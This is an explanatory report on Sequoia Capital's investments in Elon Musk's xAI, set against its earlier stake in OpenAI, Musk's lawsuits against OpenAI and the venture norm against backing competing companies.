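# Sequoia Capital's investment in Elon Musk's xAI

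## Sequoia's ties to Musk and to OpenAI before 2024

Sequoia Capital is a venture capital firm in Menlo Park, California, and an early backer of Google, Airbnb and WhatsApp. In 2024 it invested in both $6 billion funding rounds of xAI, the artificial intelligence company that Elon Musk founded in 2023. xAI makes the chatbot Grok and has been part of Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, since February 2026.

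Sequoia's investment in xAI drew notice because the firm already held shares in OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT and a direct rival of xAI. Musk was suing OpenAI at the time. The Information, the technology news site that broke the story in May 2024, thought the investment itself unsurprising, since Sequoia was backing many AI start-ups and had helped Musk buy Twitter. Venture firms had long avoided backing two competitors at once, which Bloomberg Law's *VCs Break Taboo by Backing Both Anthropic, OpenAI in AI Battle* (2026) describes as "once taboo in startup land".

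Sequoia had known Musk since 1999. It had also invested in the first start-up of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, when Altman was barely out of his teens.

### How a venture firm invests

The partners of a venture capital firm raise a fund, mostly from outside investors such as university endowments and pension funds, and use it to buy shares in private companies. Those shares don't trade on a stock exchange, so the firm usually receives no cash until an exit, when the company lists on the stock market or another company buys it. The partners keep a cut of the profit and pass the rest to the fund's investors. PayPal, the online payments company, went through both kinds of exit within months, listing in February 2002 and agreeing that summer to sell itself to eBay for $1.5 billion, according to *PayPal*, an episode of Sequoia Capital's own podcast.

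Private companies raise money in rounds, which after the earliest ones are named by letter (Series A, Series B, Series C). In each round, the company and its investors have to agree on what the company is worth. Suppose a company has 8 million shares and they agree on $10 a share, which gives it a pre-money valuation of $80 million. It then sells 2 million new shares to a venture firm for $20 million. The new cash brings the company's post-money valuation to $100 million, and the venture firm owns 20% of it. A founder with 4 million shares still has 4 million, but her stake has fallen from 50% to 40%, which investors call dilution.

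The venture firm could instead have bought 2 million of the founder's existing shares at the same price. In this secondary purchase, the $20 million would have gone to the founder and none to the company. The share count would have stayed at 8 million, so the firm would have owned 25%. According to The Information, Sequoia got its OpenAI shares through a secondary purchase.

### Musk, from X.com to Twitter

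Musk's second company was X.com, an online bank. Michael Moritz, then a Sequoia partner, backed it and joined its board in 1999. Sequoia had not invested in Musk's first company, Zip2, and had no history with him. On Sequoia Capital's podcast, Moritz recalls Musk as "fresh and new" and willing to tilt at windmills, which Moritz thought was necessary to take on the banks.

In early 2000 X.com merged with Confinity, a competitor on the same street in Palo Alto, and the combined company took the name PayPal from Confinity's payments product. Roelof Botha, a South African student at Stanford, joined that spring and became its chief financial officer. Botha says in Sequoia Capital's *Roelof Botha* that a friend had introduced him to Musk the year before. He later told Fortune that Musk "was the first person to offer me a job in America" (quoted in Garfinkle, 2026, *PayPal Mafia member and ex-Sequoia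 steward Roelof Botha joins SpaceX board*).

The job soon brought Botha into conflict with Musk. Musk, by then chief executive, wanted to move PayPal's systems to Windows, while most of the engineers from Confinity worked in Unix, and the two halves of the company fought over much else. In August 2000, while Musk was away on his honeymoon, the management team drove to Sequoia's offices with signed letters of resignation and asked the board to remove him. Botha, who says he was terrified, was among them. The board replaced Musk with Peter Thiel, one of Confinity's founders. Musk phoned Moritz from Australia and, according to Moritz, called what had happened "a heinous crime". After PayPal, Moritz invited Botha to interview at Sequoia, and Botha eventually led the firm.

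Some evidence suggests that the episode affected Sequoia's later dealings with Musk. In 2011, Sequoia turned down a chance to invest in SpaceX at a valuation in the low billions of dollars. Huxiu's *红杉曾给SpaceX打1分，如今持股价值290亿美元* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, recounts the decision as remembered by David Spector, a former Sequoia partner. Spector and a colleague, Greg McAdoo, toured the SpaceX factory and wanted to invest, but the other partners nearly laughed Spector out of the room. The price seemed frighteningly high, SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket had flown only twice, and the market for orbital launches seemed small. Some partners also had old grievances with Musk. The article is a secondhand account of one man's memory of a meeting fifteen years earlier, and the commercial objections alone would probably have been enough for Sequoia to decline.

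Shaun Maguire, a physicist by training who joined Sequoia in 2019, reopened the question of investing in SpaceX that year. According to Huxiu, the first partners' meeting about it was the most contentious that Maguire had sat through, and one partner scored the deal 1 out of 10. SpaceX had hoped for about $600 million, but Maguire proposed roughly $20 million, enough to get Sequoia an initial stake. He then sent the decision-makers a progress report about every three weeks for six months. *Sequoia's Elon Play...Seed-Stage GenAI Funding Slows* (Newcomer and Renbarger, 2024), published in the venture capital newsletter Newcomer, lists Sequoia's first investment in SpaceX at a $36 billion valuation in 2019, followed by investments at $46 billion in 2020 and $74 billion in February 2021.

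The total that Sequoia put into SpaceX is harder to pin down, because the published figures range from $800 million to more than $2 billion:

- Newcomer and Renbarger put it at roughly $800 million in May 2024.
- Maguire himself said "probably $1.2 billion" in Sourcery's *Shaun Maguire, Sequoia*, an interview from before SpaceX's stock-market listing in June 2026.
- Fortune's *Founders Fund, Andreessen Horowitz, Valor and the biggest VC winners* (2026) has more than $2 billion, on the word of a source familiar with the matter.

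The two higher figures probably differ mostly because they count different things. PE Insights' *SpaceX IPO sets up record windfall for Founders Fund, Sequoia, and Andreessen* also gives a total of about $2 billion, but attributes $800 million of it to an investment in X, the former Twitter, which has since become part of SpaceX. Subtracting that leaves about $1.2 billion, which matches Maguire's figure. The rise from $800 million in 2024 to $1.2 billion could reflect later purchases or just a better-informed source.

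Sequoia's next two Musk deals came within weeks of each other in the spring of 2022. In April, Sequoia and the investment firm Vy Capital led a $675 million Series C round in The Boring Company, which digs tunnels for cars. Maguire led the deal for Sequoia, according to his biography in Z3 Project's *Shaun Maguire*. Sequoia's share of the $675 million is not known. *While Elon Musk has been making waves with Twitter and Tesla* (Taylor, 2022) gives the company's valuation as $5.675 billion, and Newcomer gives it as $5 billion. The difference is exactly the size of the round, so the lower figure is almost certainly the pre-money valuation and the higher one the post-money valuation.

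After agreeing to buy Twitter for $44 billion, Musk disclosed in May 2022 which investors would help him pay. Axios' *Elon Musk raises $7 billion in new funding for Twitter buyout* (2022) reports about $5.2 billion in equity commitments from 18 of them. Sequoia's $800 million was the second largest, behind $1 billion from Oracle founder Larry Ellison, and made up about 15% of the total. Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Wall Street, tech investors back Elon Musk Twitter bid with $7B* reports that, according to a regulatory filing, the pledge came from the Sequoia Capital Fund. Sequoia partners Maguire, Botha, and Doug Leone, who had run the firm before Botha, led the deal together.

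Two years later, the Twitter investment looked poor. The fund manager Fidelity, another investor in the buyout, had cut its valuation of its own holding by 71.5%. Newcomer and Renbarger argue that the investment may still have helped Musk's backers, because he "clearly rewards loyalty" and firms that support him when he needs it get better access to his next company. Backing Twitter, they suggest, could be "a very expensive way to take one for the team". They also see a case for spreading money across Musk's companies, since nobody can predict which one will hold his attention.

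It's a plausible reading, though no Sequoia partner is on record giving it as the reason. A firm that simply thought Musk was very good at building companies would have acted in much the same way. Sequoia invested in xAI even though it had not backed all of his other ventures. Newcomer and Renbarger themselves reported that, as of May 2024, it was not an investor in Tesla and had passed on Neuralink, his brain-implant company. It later invested in Neuralink, which Sourcery lists among the five Musk companies in Sequoia's portfolio.

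### Altman and the OpenAI shares

Sequoia met Altman when he was a student founder. At 21 he was running flipt, later renamed Loopt, a start-up begun in his second year at Stanford that let people see on their phones where their friends were. Sequoia and another venture firm, New Enterprise Associates, led its first funding round, of $5 million, according to RCR Wireless' *Flipt scores $5M for LBS-based social calendar*. Sequoia partner Greg McAdoo, who would later tour the SpaceX factory, spoke for the deal. Loopt was no great success, and the banking company Green Dot agreed to buy it in March 2012 for $43.4 million in cash, including $9.8 million set aside to keep key employees, according to Ohanian's *Loopt (YC S05) acquired by Green Dot for $43.4M* (2012).

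Altman also invested on Sequoia's behalf. The firm runs a scout programme, which gives founders and other well-connected people a small amount of its money to invest in young companies. Sifted, a start-up news site, puts the usual sum at $100,000 over about two years and names Altman among the scouts. Scouts backed the payments firm Stripe, which became one of Sequoia's most prominent holdings, and Sifted credits the programme with leading Sequoia to it. This is consistent with the common story that Altman was the scout who made the introduction, but doesn't prove it.

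Bloomberg Law dates Sequoia's first investment in OpenAI to 2021 and adds that the firm joined several later rounds. The Information reports, without giving a date, that Sequoia bought shares from existing holders when OpenAI was valued at $20 billion. It is unclear whether this purchase was the 2021 investment.

Sequoia could have bought OpenAI shares from staff in 2021, since Mascarenhas's *OpenAI Employees Have Cashed Out $3 Billion in Shares* counts their sales from that year. The $20 billion valuation is harder to explain. OpenAI held a tender offer in 2021, an organised sale in which existing holders can sell their shares at a set price, at a valuation of about $14 billion, according to TenderOffer.co's *ChatGPT Parent OpenAI Has Doubled in Value Since 2021 With Microsoft Deal* (2023). By January 2023 the valuation had roughly doubled. The $20 billion figure could come from a separate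 sale later in 2021, or from a purchase in 2022, which would then not have been Sequoia's first. The $14 billion figure may also be wrong, or the $14 billion and $20 billion figures may count OpenAI's shares differently. TenderOffer.co's page is weak evidence because it is an automated summary of other outlets' reporting.

A single deal is the simpler and perhaps likelier explanation, but the year and the price come from different outlets, and no one has shown that they refer to the same purchase. If Sequoia bought existing shares, as The Information reported, the money went to the sellers and not to OpenAI.

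Alfred Lin and Pat Grady were the key investors behind Sequoia's OpenAI bet, according to *Sequoia Capital shakes things up with leadership change* (Clark, 2025). Neither led the firm's Musk deals. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, Lin publicly supported him. Investors could offer little more than public support, because the board belonged to the non-profit that controlled OpenAI and shareholders had no vote on it. Within four days, *OpenAI's investors are trying to bring Sam Altman back* (Beltran, 2023) reported on investors' efforts to reverse the decision, and Altman had his job back within a week.

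Musk's connection to OpenAI is older than Sequoia's. He founded it with Altman and several others in 2015 as a non-profit research laboratory, and left its board in 2018. In March 2023, a few months after ChatGPT made OpenAI famous, he set up xAI to compete with it.

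## The 2024 xAI funding rounds

Musk denied the first reports that xAI was raising money. On 19 January 2024, Chapman, Ludlow and Roof reported in Bloomberg's *Elon Musk's AI startup that hopes to leapfrog OpenAI is halfway to...* (2024) that investors had committed $500 million towards a $1 billion goal, at a valuation of $15 billion to $20 billion. Musk called this "simply not accurate", according to SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk denies report indicating his AI startup, xAI, has raised $500M* (2024). A week later, the Financial Times reported a target of up to $6 billion. Musk replied that "xAI is not raising capital" and that he had discussed it with nobody, according to The Irish Times' *Elon Musk's xAI raises $6bn in bid to challenge OpenAI*, published in May after xAI had raised the $6 billion.

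Musk may have meant only that he had not yet spoken to investors himself. Garfinkle (2024), in *Let's talk about why Elon Musk needs $6 billion for xAI*, noted that Morgan Stanley was reportedly already involved in a fundraising. Garfinkle also doubted that Musk would raise much money from American venture firms, because many of them, including Sequoia, had already bought shares in OpenAI. That was a sensible guess given the industry's old habits, but Sequoia agreed to invest within three months.

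### The Series B

In April, Jared Birchall, who runs Musk's family office, told prospective investors that xAI was raising $3 billion at a pre-money valuation of $15 billion. Demand was so high that within days the offer changed to $6 billion at $18 billion. A source quoted in RetailWire's *Elon Musk's OpenAI Rival xAI Is Raising $6 Billion in Funding* (2024) summed up the email announcing the change as "don't complain because a lot of other people want in". The new terms raised the share price by 20% and increased the stake on sale from a sixth of the company to a quarter.

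The Financial Times reported in April that Musk had invited the investors who financed his Twitter takeover ahead of others. By May it had learned that backers of his other companies, including SpaceX, also had first refusal. According to The Irish Times, one participant told the Financial Times that investors who had raised questions about Musk's other ventures could not get into the round. Investors committed on private video calls with Musk, Birchall and some engineers, so they did not know exactly who else was investing.

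In April, The Information was the first to name Sequoia as one of the investors, citing one person close to the deal. The Financial Times then confirmed the commitment with several people but could not determine its size. Sequoia declined to comment.

xAI announced the round on 26 May 2024, while Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI was pending. xAI named Sequoia alongside Valor Equity Partners, Vy Capital, Andreessen Horowitz, Fidelity, the Saudi prince Alwaleed bin Talal and his Kingdom Holding, "amongst others". The announcement gave no valuation and no individual amounts. Musk supplied the valuation in a post on X, $18 billion pre-money, which both South China Morning Post's *Elon Musk's xAI raises US$6 billion from investors* and Fortune's *Elon Musk's xAI raises $6 billion from Sequoia, Andreessen, and Saudi royals* (2024) reported.

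xAI raised $6 billion at a pre-money valuation of $18 billion, so its post-money valuation was $24 billion and the new investors together bought 25% of the company. Some press reports give the valuation as $18 billion and others as $24 billion, but they describe the same deal. The money went to xAI itself, which planned to spend it on its first products, infrastructure and research.

Sequoia took "a small part" of the round, according to Newcomer and Renbarger. Nobody would tell them the exact amount, but it didn't sound to them like one of the firm's larger Musk investments. Every $100 million bought about 0.4% of xAI, so even $800 million, the amount Sequoia put into Twitter, would have bought only 3.3%.

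### Reasons for and against investing

Sequoia declined to comment, so journalists supplied the reasons for its investment. Newcomer and Renbarger's arguments about loyalty and spreading money across Musk's companies applied directly to xAI. They cited Tesla as an example of his wandering attention. Tesla's valuation rested partly on the promise of self-driving cars, but Musk was building his AI company outside Tesla, so an investor who had bet only on that company could miss out on xAI.

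Newcomer and Renbarger also thought that Musk suited the direction Sequoia was taking under Botha. Leone had made his name with business software and online marketplaces, which had gone out of fashion, while Botha's Sequoia was moving towards hardware and riskier technology. They argue that a firm with $56 billion under management has to take "some very big swings". Sequoia's investment in SpaceX had made those easier to afford. A source told them that the stake had cost roughly $800 million and was probably worth more than $2.5 billion. The paper gain was larger than everything the firm had invested in Musk's other companies.

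Their main worry was dependence on Musk. SpaceX had an effective president in Gwynne Shotwell, but they thought X and xAI were the companies that most needed his attention. He brought xAI recruits and free publicity, and presumably both would suffer if he lost interest.

Kate Clark was more hostile in *Great—More Money for Musk*, a column for The Information in early May. She called the round a reminder of "what's wrong with venture capital". She wrote that investors felt unable to refuse Musk because he might shut them out of his next success, and that some hoped investing in xAI would get them a bigger share of SpaceX. She cited X as a warning, since it had lost users and advertisers under Musk and was worth less than half of what he had paid.

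Clark and Newcomer describe a similar incentive but disagree about whether it is a good reason to invest. If access to SpaceX shares was valuable enough, a small investment in xAI could make sense even for a partner who thought little of Grok. Sequoia's small part in the round is consistent with that explanation, but equally consistent with ordinary caution about a year-old company valued at $18 billion.

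It is also debatable how much the markdown of X should have counted against xAI. Raines argues in *Investors in flailing social network X might snatch victory from the jaws...*, written later in 2024, that AI data centres are closer to what Musk had built at Tesla and SpaceX than to a social network. The fall in X's value was good evidence about how Musk handled advertisers, on whom xAI didn't depend. But xAI did depend on X for data and users, so the two companies' fortunes were linked.

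Access to computing power was another attraction, one that had little to do with xAI's prospects. Some prospective investors were exploring whether they could receive it in addition to shares or instead of them, according to Chapman and colleagues. A venture firm could have passed it on to the AI start-ups it backed when chips were scarce. It is not publicly known whether Sequoia asked for any.

In June 2024, less than four weeks after xAI's announcement, Sequoia partner David Cahn published the essay "AI's $600B Question". He estimated that the AI industry would need about $600 billion a year in revenue to justify its spending on chips and data centres, and could see only a fraction of that coming in. Cahn was writing about the whole industry and still expected AI to create a great deal of value, so the essay is weak evidence of any disagreement inside Sequoia over xAI.

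### The Series C

xAI spent the months after the Series B building Colossus, a data centre in Memphis with 100,000 Nvidia chips, which it says took 122 days. Greg Osuri, who runs a marketplace for computing power, had half predicted this in January from the size of the sum alone. He told Garfinkle that $6 billion was too much for training a model and too little for making chips, which left a data centre.

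On 23 December 2024, xAI (2024) announced a Series C round of another $6 billion. Sequoia was again among the named investors, with Andreessen Horowitz, BlackRock, Fidelity, Kingdom Holdings, Lightspeed, Morgan Stanley, Valor, Vy Capital and three Gulf state-backed funds. The chipmakers Nvidia and AMD also took part. In a required filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, xAI reported 97 investors and a minimum contribution of $77,593 but did not name the investors, according to OODA Loop's *xAI valuation reaches over $40 billion after $6 billion funding round*. Neither the announcement nor the filing shows how much Sequoia invested.

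The Series C valuation is less certain than the Series B valuation. OODA Loop's headline gives more than $40 billion, while according to press reports in November, xAI was aiming for $50 billion. Investors in the round bought 12% of the company if the post-money valuation was $50 billion, or 15% if it was $40 billion. At $50 billion, an investor who bought 1% in May and nothing later would have owned 0.88% by the end of December, but the value of that stake would have risen from $240 million to $440 million.

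According to OODA Loop, the Financial Times reported that only investors from the previous round could take part in the December round. BlackRock, Lightspeed and several others on the December list do not appear in xAI's May announcement of its Series B, but that announcement did not name every investor, so they may have taken part in both rounds. If the report is right, a firm that turned Musk down in May could not invest in December. That somewhat supports the argument that Musk's loyal backers get better access, at least within xAI.

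### The 25% for investors in X

Sequoia may also have obtained xAI shares through its investment in Twitter. In November 2023 Musk posted that "X Corp investors will own 25% of xAI", and Sequoia was one of those investors. He didn't say whether they would have to pay for the shares. The figure happens to match the 25% that xAI sold in the Series B, but Musk made the promise months before anyone had set the terms of that round.

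A person with knowledge of the arrangement told Chapman and colleagues in January 2024 that each investor in X could invest in xAI at least 25% of what it had invested in X. By this account, the promise was an invitation to invest, and Sequoia, with $800 million in X, would have had the right to invest at least $200 million.

Such a right would not by itself have given X's investors a quarter of xAI. Musk had raised $7.1 billion from outside investors for the Twitter purchase. A quarter of that, about $1.8 billion, would have bought roughly 7% of xAI at the Series B price. To reach 25%, the outside investors would have had to invest far more than the minimum, or Musk would have had to count himself, as X's largest shareholder, among the investors.

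A year later the Financial Times gave a different account. The Deep Dive's *Is Elon Musk Rewarding Loyalty or Selling Opportunity with xAI Stakes?* quotes the newspaper's report that X's investors had been "granted a quarter of the equity" across both fundraising rounds, and that the latest new shares had not diluted them. "Granted" suggests a gift, but The Deep Dive notes that nobody had confirmed whether the investors paid. It also quotes an analyst known as Keubiko, who understood that they had received only an opportunity to invest.

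The claim about dilution doesn't settle the matter either. If X's investors held 25% before the Series C and the round sold 12% of the company, their stake would have fallen to 22%. Keeping 25% would have required shares worth another 3% of the company, or $1.5 billion at a $50 billion valuation. Either X's investors paid for those shares, or xAI issued them for free and diluted the other shareholders slightly more.

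Raines calculated that a gift of a quarter of xAI would have been worth $12.5 billion to X's investors as a group at a $50 billion valuation, more than the $9.4 billion at which Fidelity's latest markdown valued the whole of X. Sequoia's $800 million was about 2.6% of the roughly $31 billion of equity in the Twitter purchase, since about $13 billion of the $44 billion price was debt. If xAI had divided the 25% in proportion to equity, Sequoia would have received around 0.65% of the company, worth about $155 million at the Series B valuation.

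That is close to the 0.8% that $200 million would have bought, so the two accounts differ mainly over whether Sequoia paid for its shares. If it did, the allocation may not have been a separate source of shares. Sequoia could have used its right as an X investor to make the investment that xAI announced in May. An invitation to buy seems somewhat more likely, because it fits the first refusal that Musk's backers had in the Series B, but it doesn't explain the reported protection from dilution.

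### Sequoia's later purchases

In March 2025 xAI bought X with shares. The deal valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion, so Sequoia's remaining stake in X became a stake in a combined company worth $113 billion on paper. Musk controlled both companies, so those prices are a poor guide to what an outside buyer would have paid.

That summer, xAI arranged for employees to sell $300 million of their shares to outside buyers at the same $113 billion valuation, according to The Irish Times' *Elon Musk's xAI seeks $113bn valuation in share sale* (2025). In July the New York Times, citing internal documents, reported that about two dozen firms, including Sequoia, were buying $250 million of the stock. Shanthi M's *Elon Musk's xAI Reportedly Snags Backing From Dozens Of PE Investors* (2025) and Gizmodo's *VC Men Pour $250 Million Into Musk's 'White Genocide'-Obsessed AI Business* both relay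 the report. The purchases averaged about $10 million a firm, and Fidelity planned to spend about $20 million. The amount Sequoia spent is not known, but it was probably small compared with its other investments in Musk's companies. Sequoia had also just joined Neuralink's $650 million funding round, according to The Deep Dive's *xAI Scales Back from $20B Fundraising to $300M Share Sale*.

No available evidence shows that Sequoia bought newly issued xAI shares after 2024. Bloomberg's *Musk's XAI Raises $10 Billion at $200 Billion Valuation* (2025) describes a September 2025 round and cites a source who listed Valor, the Qatar Investment Authority and Kingdom Holding as investors. xAI (2026) announced a $20 billion Series E in January 2026, weeks before SpaceX took the company over. It named eight investors, including Valor, Fidelity, Nvidia and Cisco's investment arm, but not Sequoia. The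 list ended with "amongst other key partners", so Sequoia could have taken part without xAI naming it.

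## Backing both OpenAI and xAI during Musk's lawsuit, 2024 to 2026

The old norm against backing two competitors had practical reasons. A firm's partners often sit on a company's board, read its plans and accounts, and help it find staff and customers. Partners who did this for two rivals would know both companies' secrets and have to decide which one to introduce to a promising recruit. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Sequoia Capital is Reportedly Joining Anthropic's Latest Funding Round* says firms also had a financial reason, since they preferred to put their money and influence behind the one company they expected to win.

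Sequoia once gave up $21 million to keep to this norm. In March 2020 it exited its recent investment in Finix, a payments start-up, after deciding that Finix competed with Stripe. Finix kept the money, and Sequoia surrendered its shares, its board seat and its contractual right to see the company's confidential financial and business information.

Four years later, Sequoia owned shares in both OpenAI and xAI. It took only a small part of xAI's Series B, which is easier to defend than its role at Finix, where it had led the funding round and sat on the board. But unlike Stripe and Finix, OpenAI and xAI were soon fighting each other in court.

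### Musk's lawsuits against OpenAI

Musk first sued OpenAI and Altman in a California state court on 29 February 2024, accusing them of abandoning the non-profit mission for which he had donated money. He withdrew the suit on 11 June, about two weeks after xAI announced its Series B, and filed a new one in federal court on 5 August. On 14 November he expanded it to 26 claims and added xAI as a plaintiff and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, as a defendant.

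When Sequoia invested in xAI's Series B in May 2024, Musk was suing OpenAI in his own name. By the time xAI announced its Series C that December, xAI itself was suing OpenAI, so Sequoia was investing in one of its companies while that company sued another.

A victory for xAI could also have hurt Sequoia. In late November Musk's lawyers asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that would, among other things, stop OpenAI from becoming a for-profit company until the case was decided. They warned in Toberoff & Associates' *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2024) that existing investments in OpenAI would be difficult to unwind if Musk won at trial. Sequoia's was one of those investments. There is no evidence that Sequoia supported the lawsuit, and Musk could pay his lawyers without its money.

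### The "fund no competitors" claim

The same motion raised the question of whether a firm could back both companies. In October 2024 OpenAI closed a $6.6 billion funding round that could value it at $157 billion, according to The Star's *OpenAI fires back at Elon Musk bid to block for-profit conversion* (2024). News outlets reported that OpenAI had asked investors in the round not to fund five rivals: xAI, Anthropic, Safe Superintelligence, Perplexity and Glean. Sequoia already had shares in xAI, Safe Superintelligence and Glean.

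Musk's lawyers called the request a "Fund No Competitors" edict and argued that it was a group boycott, which US antitrust law forbids. In a typical group boycott, competitors agree to cut a rival off from something it needs, in this case capital. The lawyers argued either that OpenAI and Microsoft, which both sell AI products, had acted together against xAI, or that OpenAI had pressed its investors into an agreement among themselves, known as a hub-and-spoke boycott.

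For the hub-and-spoke version, the lawyers had to show that the investors had agreed with one another and not just with OpenAI. They argued that no investor would gain by avoiding xAI unless all the others did too, because otherwise some could invest in several AI labs while the rest could not. This argument leaves out what OpenAI was offering in return. An investor who badly wanted OpenAI shares might have promised to stay out of xAI whatever the others did.

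At the judge's hearing on the motion, xAI pressed for a statement from Altman, and OpenAI supplied a sworn declaration. In it, Altman denied telling any investor in the October round that it had to forgo xAI or any other competitor to take part. He said the condition applied only to certain investors who were to have continuing access to OpenAI's confidential information. OpenAI would have to end that access if they made "non-passive investments in OpenAI's competitors". He called this standard in the industry.

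The two accounts differ less than the argument in court suggests. According to a press report quoted in the motion, OpenAI offered investors shares but wanted them to be meaningfully involved in the business, and therefore not committed to competitors. Both accounts link exclusivity to close involvement, but they differ on whether the penalty was losing the chance to buy shares or losing access to information.

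Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the US District Court for the Northern District of California refused the injunction on 4 March 2025 in her *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025). She found that Musk had no standing to bring the boycott claim personally and that xAI, the remaining plaintiff on that claim, had produced very little evidence. Its main exhibits were three news articles, from the Financial Times, Reuters and the Wall Street Journal. She gave them little weight because newspaper articles are hearsay, though a judge may consider hearsay at the preliminary injunction stage.

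xAI admitted that it could not provide a declaration from a single investor. It did submit some late statements, including one from its own chief financial officer, who said that a venture investor with a stake in OpenAI had refused to invest in xAI because of the edict. The judge disregarded these because xAI should have filed them with its motion, and added that they would not have changed the result. Nor had xAI shown any agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft. Microsoft's large investment in OpenAI didn't prove one.

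She also thought OpenAI might have had a legitimate business reason for the request. OpenAI had argued that experienced investors are more useful to a young company if they can see its confidential information, and that an investor heavily involved with a competitor could misuse what it saw. xAI had not rebutted this.

Finally, xAI had to show that it would suffer irreparable harm without the injunction. By then it had raised over $11 billion, some of it from OpenAI's investors. At the hearing, the judge had already called the claim "a stretch" and remarked, "I have billionaires versus billionaires here," according to Law360's *OpenAI Judge Rips Musk's 'Broad' Bid To Block For-Profit*.

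The judge decided only that xAI had not proved enough to justify an exceptional order before trial, and expressly took no position on what OpenAI had told its investors.

### Where Sequoia stood

Sequoia fits the judge's description of OpenAI investors who had also funded xAI, though neither the motion nor the order names it. xAI announced Sequoia's second investment more than two months after the reported request, so OpenAI either didn't impose the condition on Sequoia or imposed it in a form that Sequoia could accept.

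If Altman's account is right, the condition could have hurt Sequoia only if the firm had access to OpenAI's confidential information and its xAI stake counted as non-passive. Whether either was true is not publicly known.

Altman did not define "non-passive" in the passages that the judge quoted. By comparison, US merger rules exempt an investor from reporting a purchase that leaves it with up to 10% of a company's voting shares, if it does not intend to influence the company's basic business decisions. Sequoia's investment in xAI looks passive by that standard, because its stake was almost certainly well below 10%, and xAI's announcements did not mention a board seat for Sequoia or name it as leading either round. But OpenAI was free to write a stricter definition into its contracts, such as one covering an investor who regularly advised a competitor's founder.

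Sequoia's information rights in OpenAI are just as unclear. The Information reported that Sequoia bought shares from existing holders. Such buyers often receive fewer rights than investors who buy from the company and can negotiate for them, so Sequoia may have had little access to lose. It could also have obtained rights in a later round. Bloomberg Law reports that Sequoia invested in several rounds after 2021 but does not list them, so it is unclear whether Sequoia took part in the October 2024 round. If it did not, OpenAI may never have presented it with the condition.

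The condition was probably not much of a problem for Sequoia in 2024. Altman's version of the rule allowed investments like Sequoia's small, seemingly passive stake in xAI. This conclusion depends on his declaration being accurate, though he made it under oath and xAI found no investor willing to contradict him.

Musk created another possible conflict on 10 February 2025, the week after the injunction hearing, when his lawyer sent OpenAI's board an offer of $97.375 billion for all the assets of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI. OpenAI's lawyers told the judge that Musk could hardly object to any transfer of those assets while trying to buy them himself. The judge did not need the letter to reach her decision, but noted that it undermined the claim of irreparable harm.

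Musk made the offer on behalf of a group of buyers whom the order does not identify. Press reports at the time named xAI, Valor Equity Partners, Vy Capital, Baron Capital, Atreides Management, 8VC and the Hollywood executive Ari Emanuel's investment fund. Sequoia was not among them, so it probably took no direct part. It still had an indirect interest in the bid through its xAI shares, and it also had a stake in the OpenAI business that the buyers wanted to control. OpenAI's board rejected the offer.

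### The 2026 trial and the remaining claims

When Gonzalez Rogers refused the injunction, she offered Musk an early trial on his central claim, that OpenAI had broken a charitable trust by pursuing profit with his donations. She put the antitrust claims on hold, and Law360's *OpenAI And Musk Get 2026 Trial Date, Likely Sans Microsoft* reported that the trial was scheduled for March 2026. In January 2026 she refused to throw out the charitable-trust claim before trial, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* reported, although she found the evidence unclear.

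The trial began in Oakland in late April. Just before it started, Musk dropped his fraud claims, which left two of the original 26 claims, according to Fortune (2026). He sought up to $134 billion for OpenAI's charitable arm rather than for himself. An award that large against OpenAI's for-profit business would have badly hurt its shareholders, including Sequoia.

Musk lost on 18 May. After about two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found unanimously that he had waited too long to sue. Their verdict was only advisory, but the judge accepted it the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports that both claims, for breach of the charitable trust and for unjust enrichment, failed because he missed the filing deadline. The jury therefore did not have to decide whether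 Microsoft had helped with a breach, or whether Musk's efforts to hire away OpenAI's staff for a rival business should count against him.

Musk vowed to appeal and complained that he had lost on a "calendar technicality", according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* (2026). He was right that the jury had not ruled on whether OpenAI betrayed its mission. It is unclear how far the appeal has progressed.

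The boycott claim was not part of this trial. Swift (2026), in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about US antitrust claims*, reported that both sides were now focused on a possible second phase covering the antitrust claims. Swift thought three weeks of testimony about fierce competition in AI would make those claims harder to prove. In July Musk won an order that could lead the court to consider them. Swift and Wilts (2026), in *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss*, doubted that the claims would progress far because the judge was sceptical. No later ruling on them has been found.

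Sequoia's investments in both companies weaken Musk's boycott claim, because a boycott that cut xAI off from OpenAI's investors should have stopped a firm like Sequoia. But OpenAI's request could still have frightened off other investors, as xAI's finance chief said it had, and a boycott doesn't have to be complete to be illegal.

Musk's companies and OpenAI have other disputes. OpenAI filed counterclaims against Musk in 2025, and the judge let its allegations of a "years-long harassment campaign" proceed, according to PYMNTS's *Judge Lets OpenAI's Harassment Claims Against Musk Proceed*. Musk is also suing OpenAI and Apple in Texas.

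xAI brought a separate suit accusing OpenAI of stealing its trade secrets. A different federal judge, Rita Lin, dismissed it on 15 June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI* (2026). xAI could not file an amended complaint, Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* adds. The suit failed, but it shows why either company might worry about an investor who could see both sets of secrets.

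### Anthropic and the case for owning rivals

Before 2026, a common view was that Sequoia's xAI investment was a bet on Musk more than on a second AI lab. On this view, Sequoia had made an exception for Musk rather than abandoned the norm against backing competitors, which fits its small stake in xAI and its many other investments in his companies. OpenAI had less reason to be reassured, since xAI could use the money to compete with ChatGPT whatever Sequoia's motive.

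The explanation doesn't account for Sequoia's investment in Anthropic. Former OpenAI employees founded the company, which makes the chatbot Claude, in 2021. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) listed Sequoia among thirty significant investors in a $30 billion round at a post-money valuation of $380 billion. Three months later, ten days after Musk's defeat in court, Anthropic (2026) announced that Sequoia was one of four firms that led a $65 billion round at $965 billion. The announcement quoted Alfred Lin, a key figure in Sequoia's OpenAI investment and by then one of the firm's two leaders. He praised Anthropic for "building the bridge" to the future of business AI.

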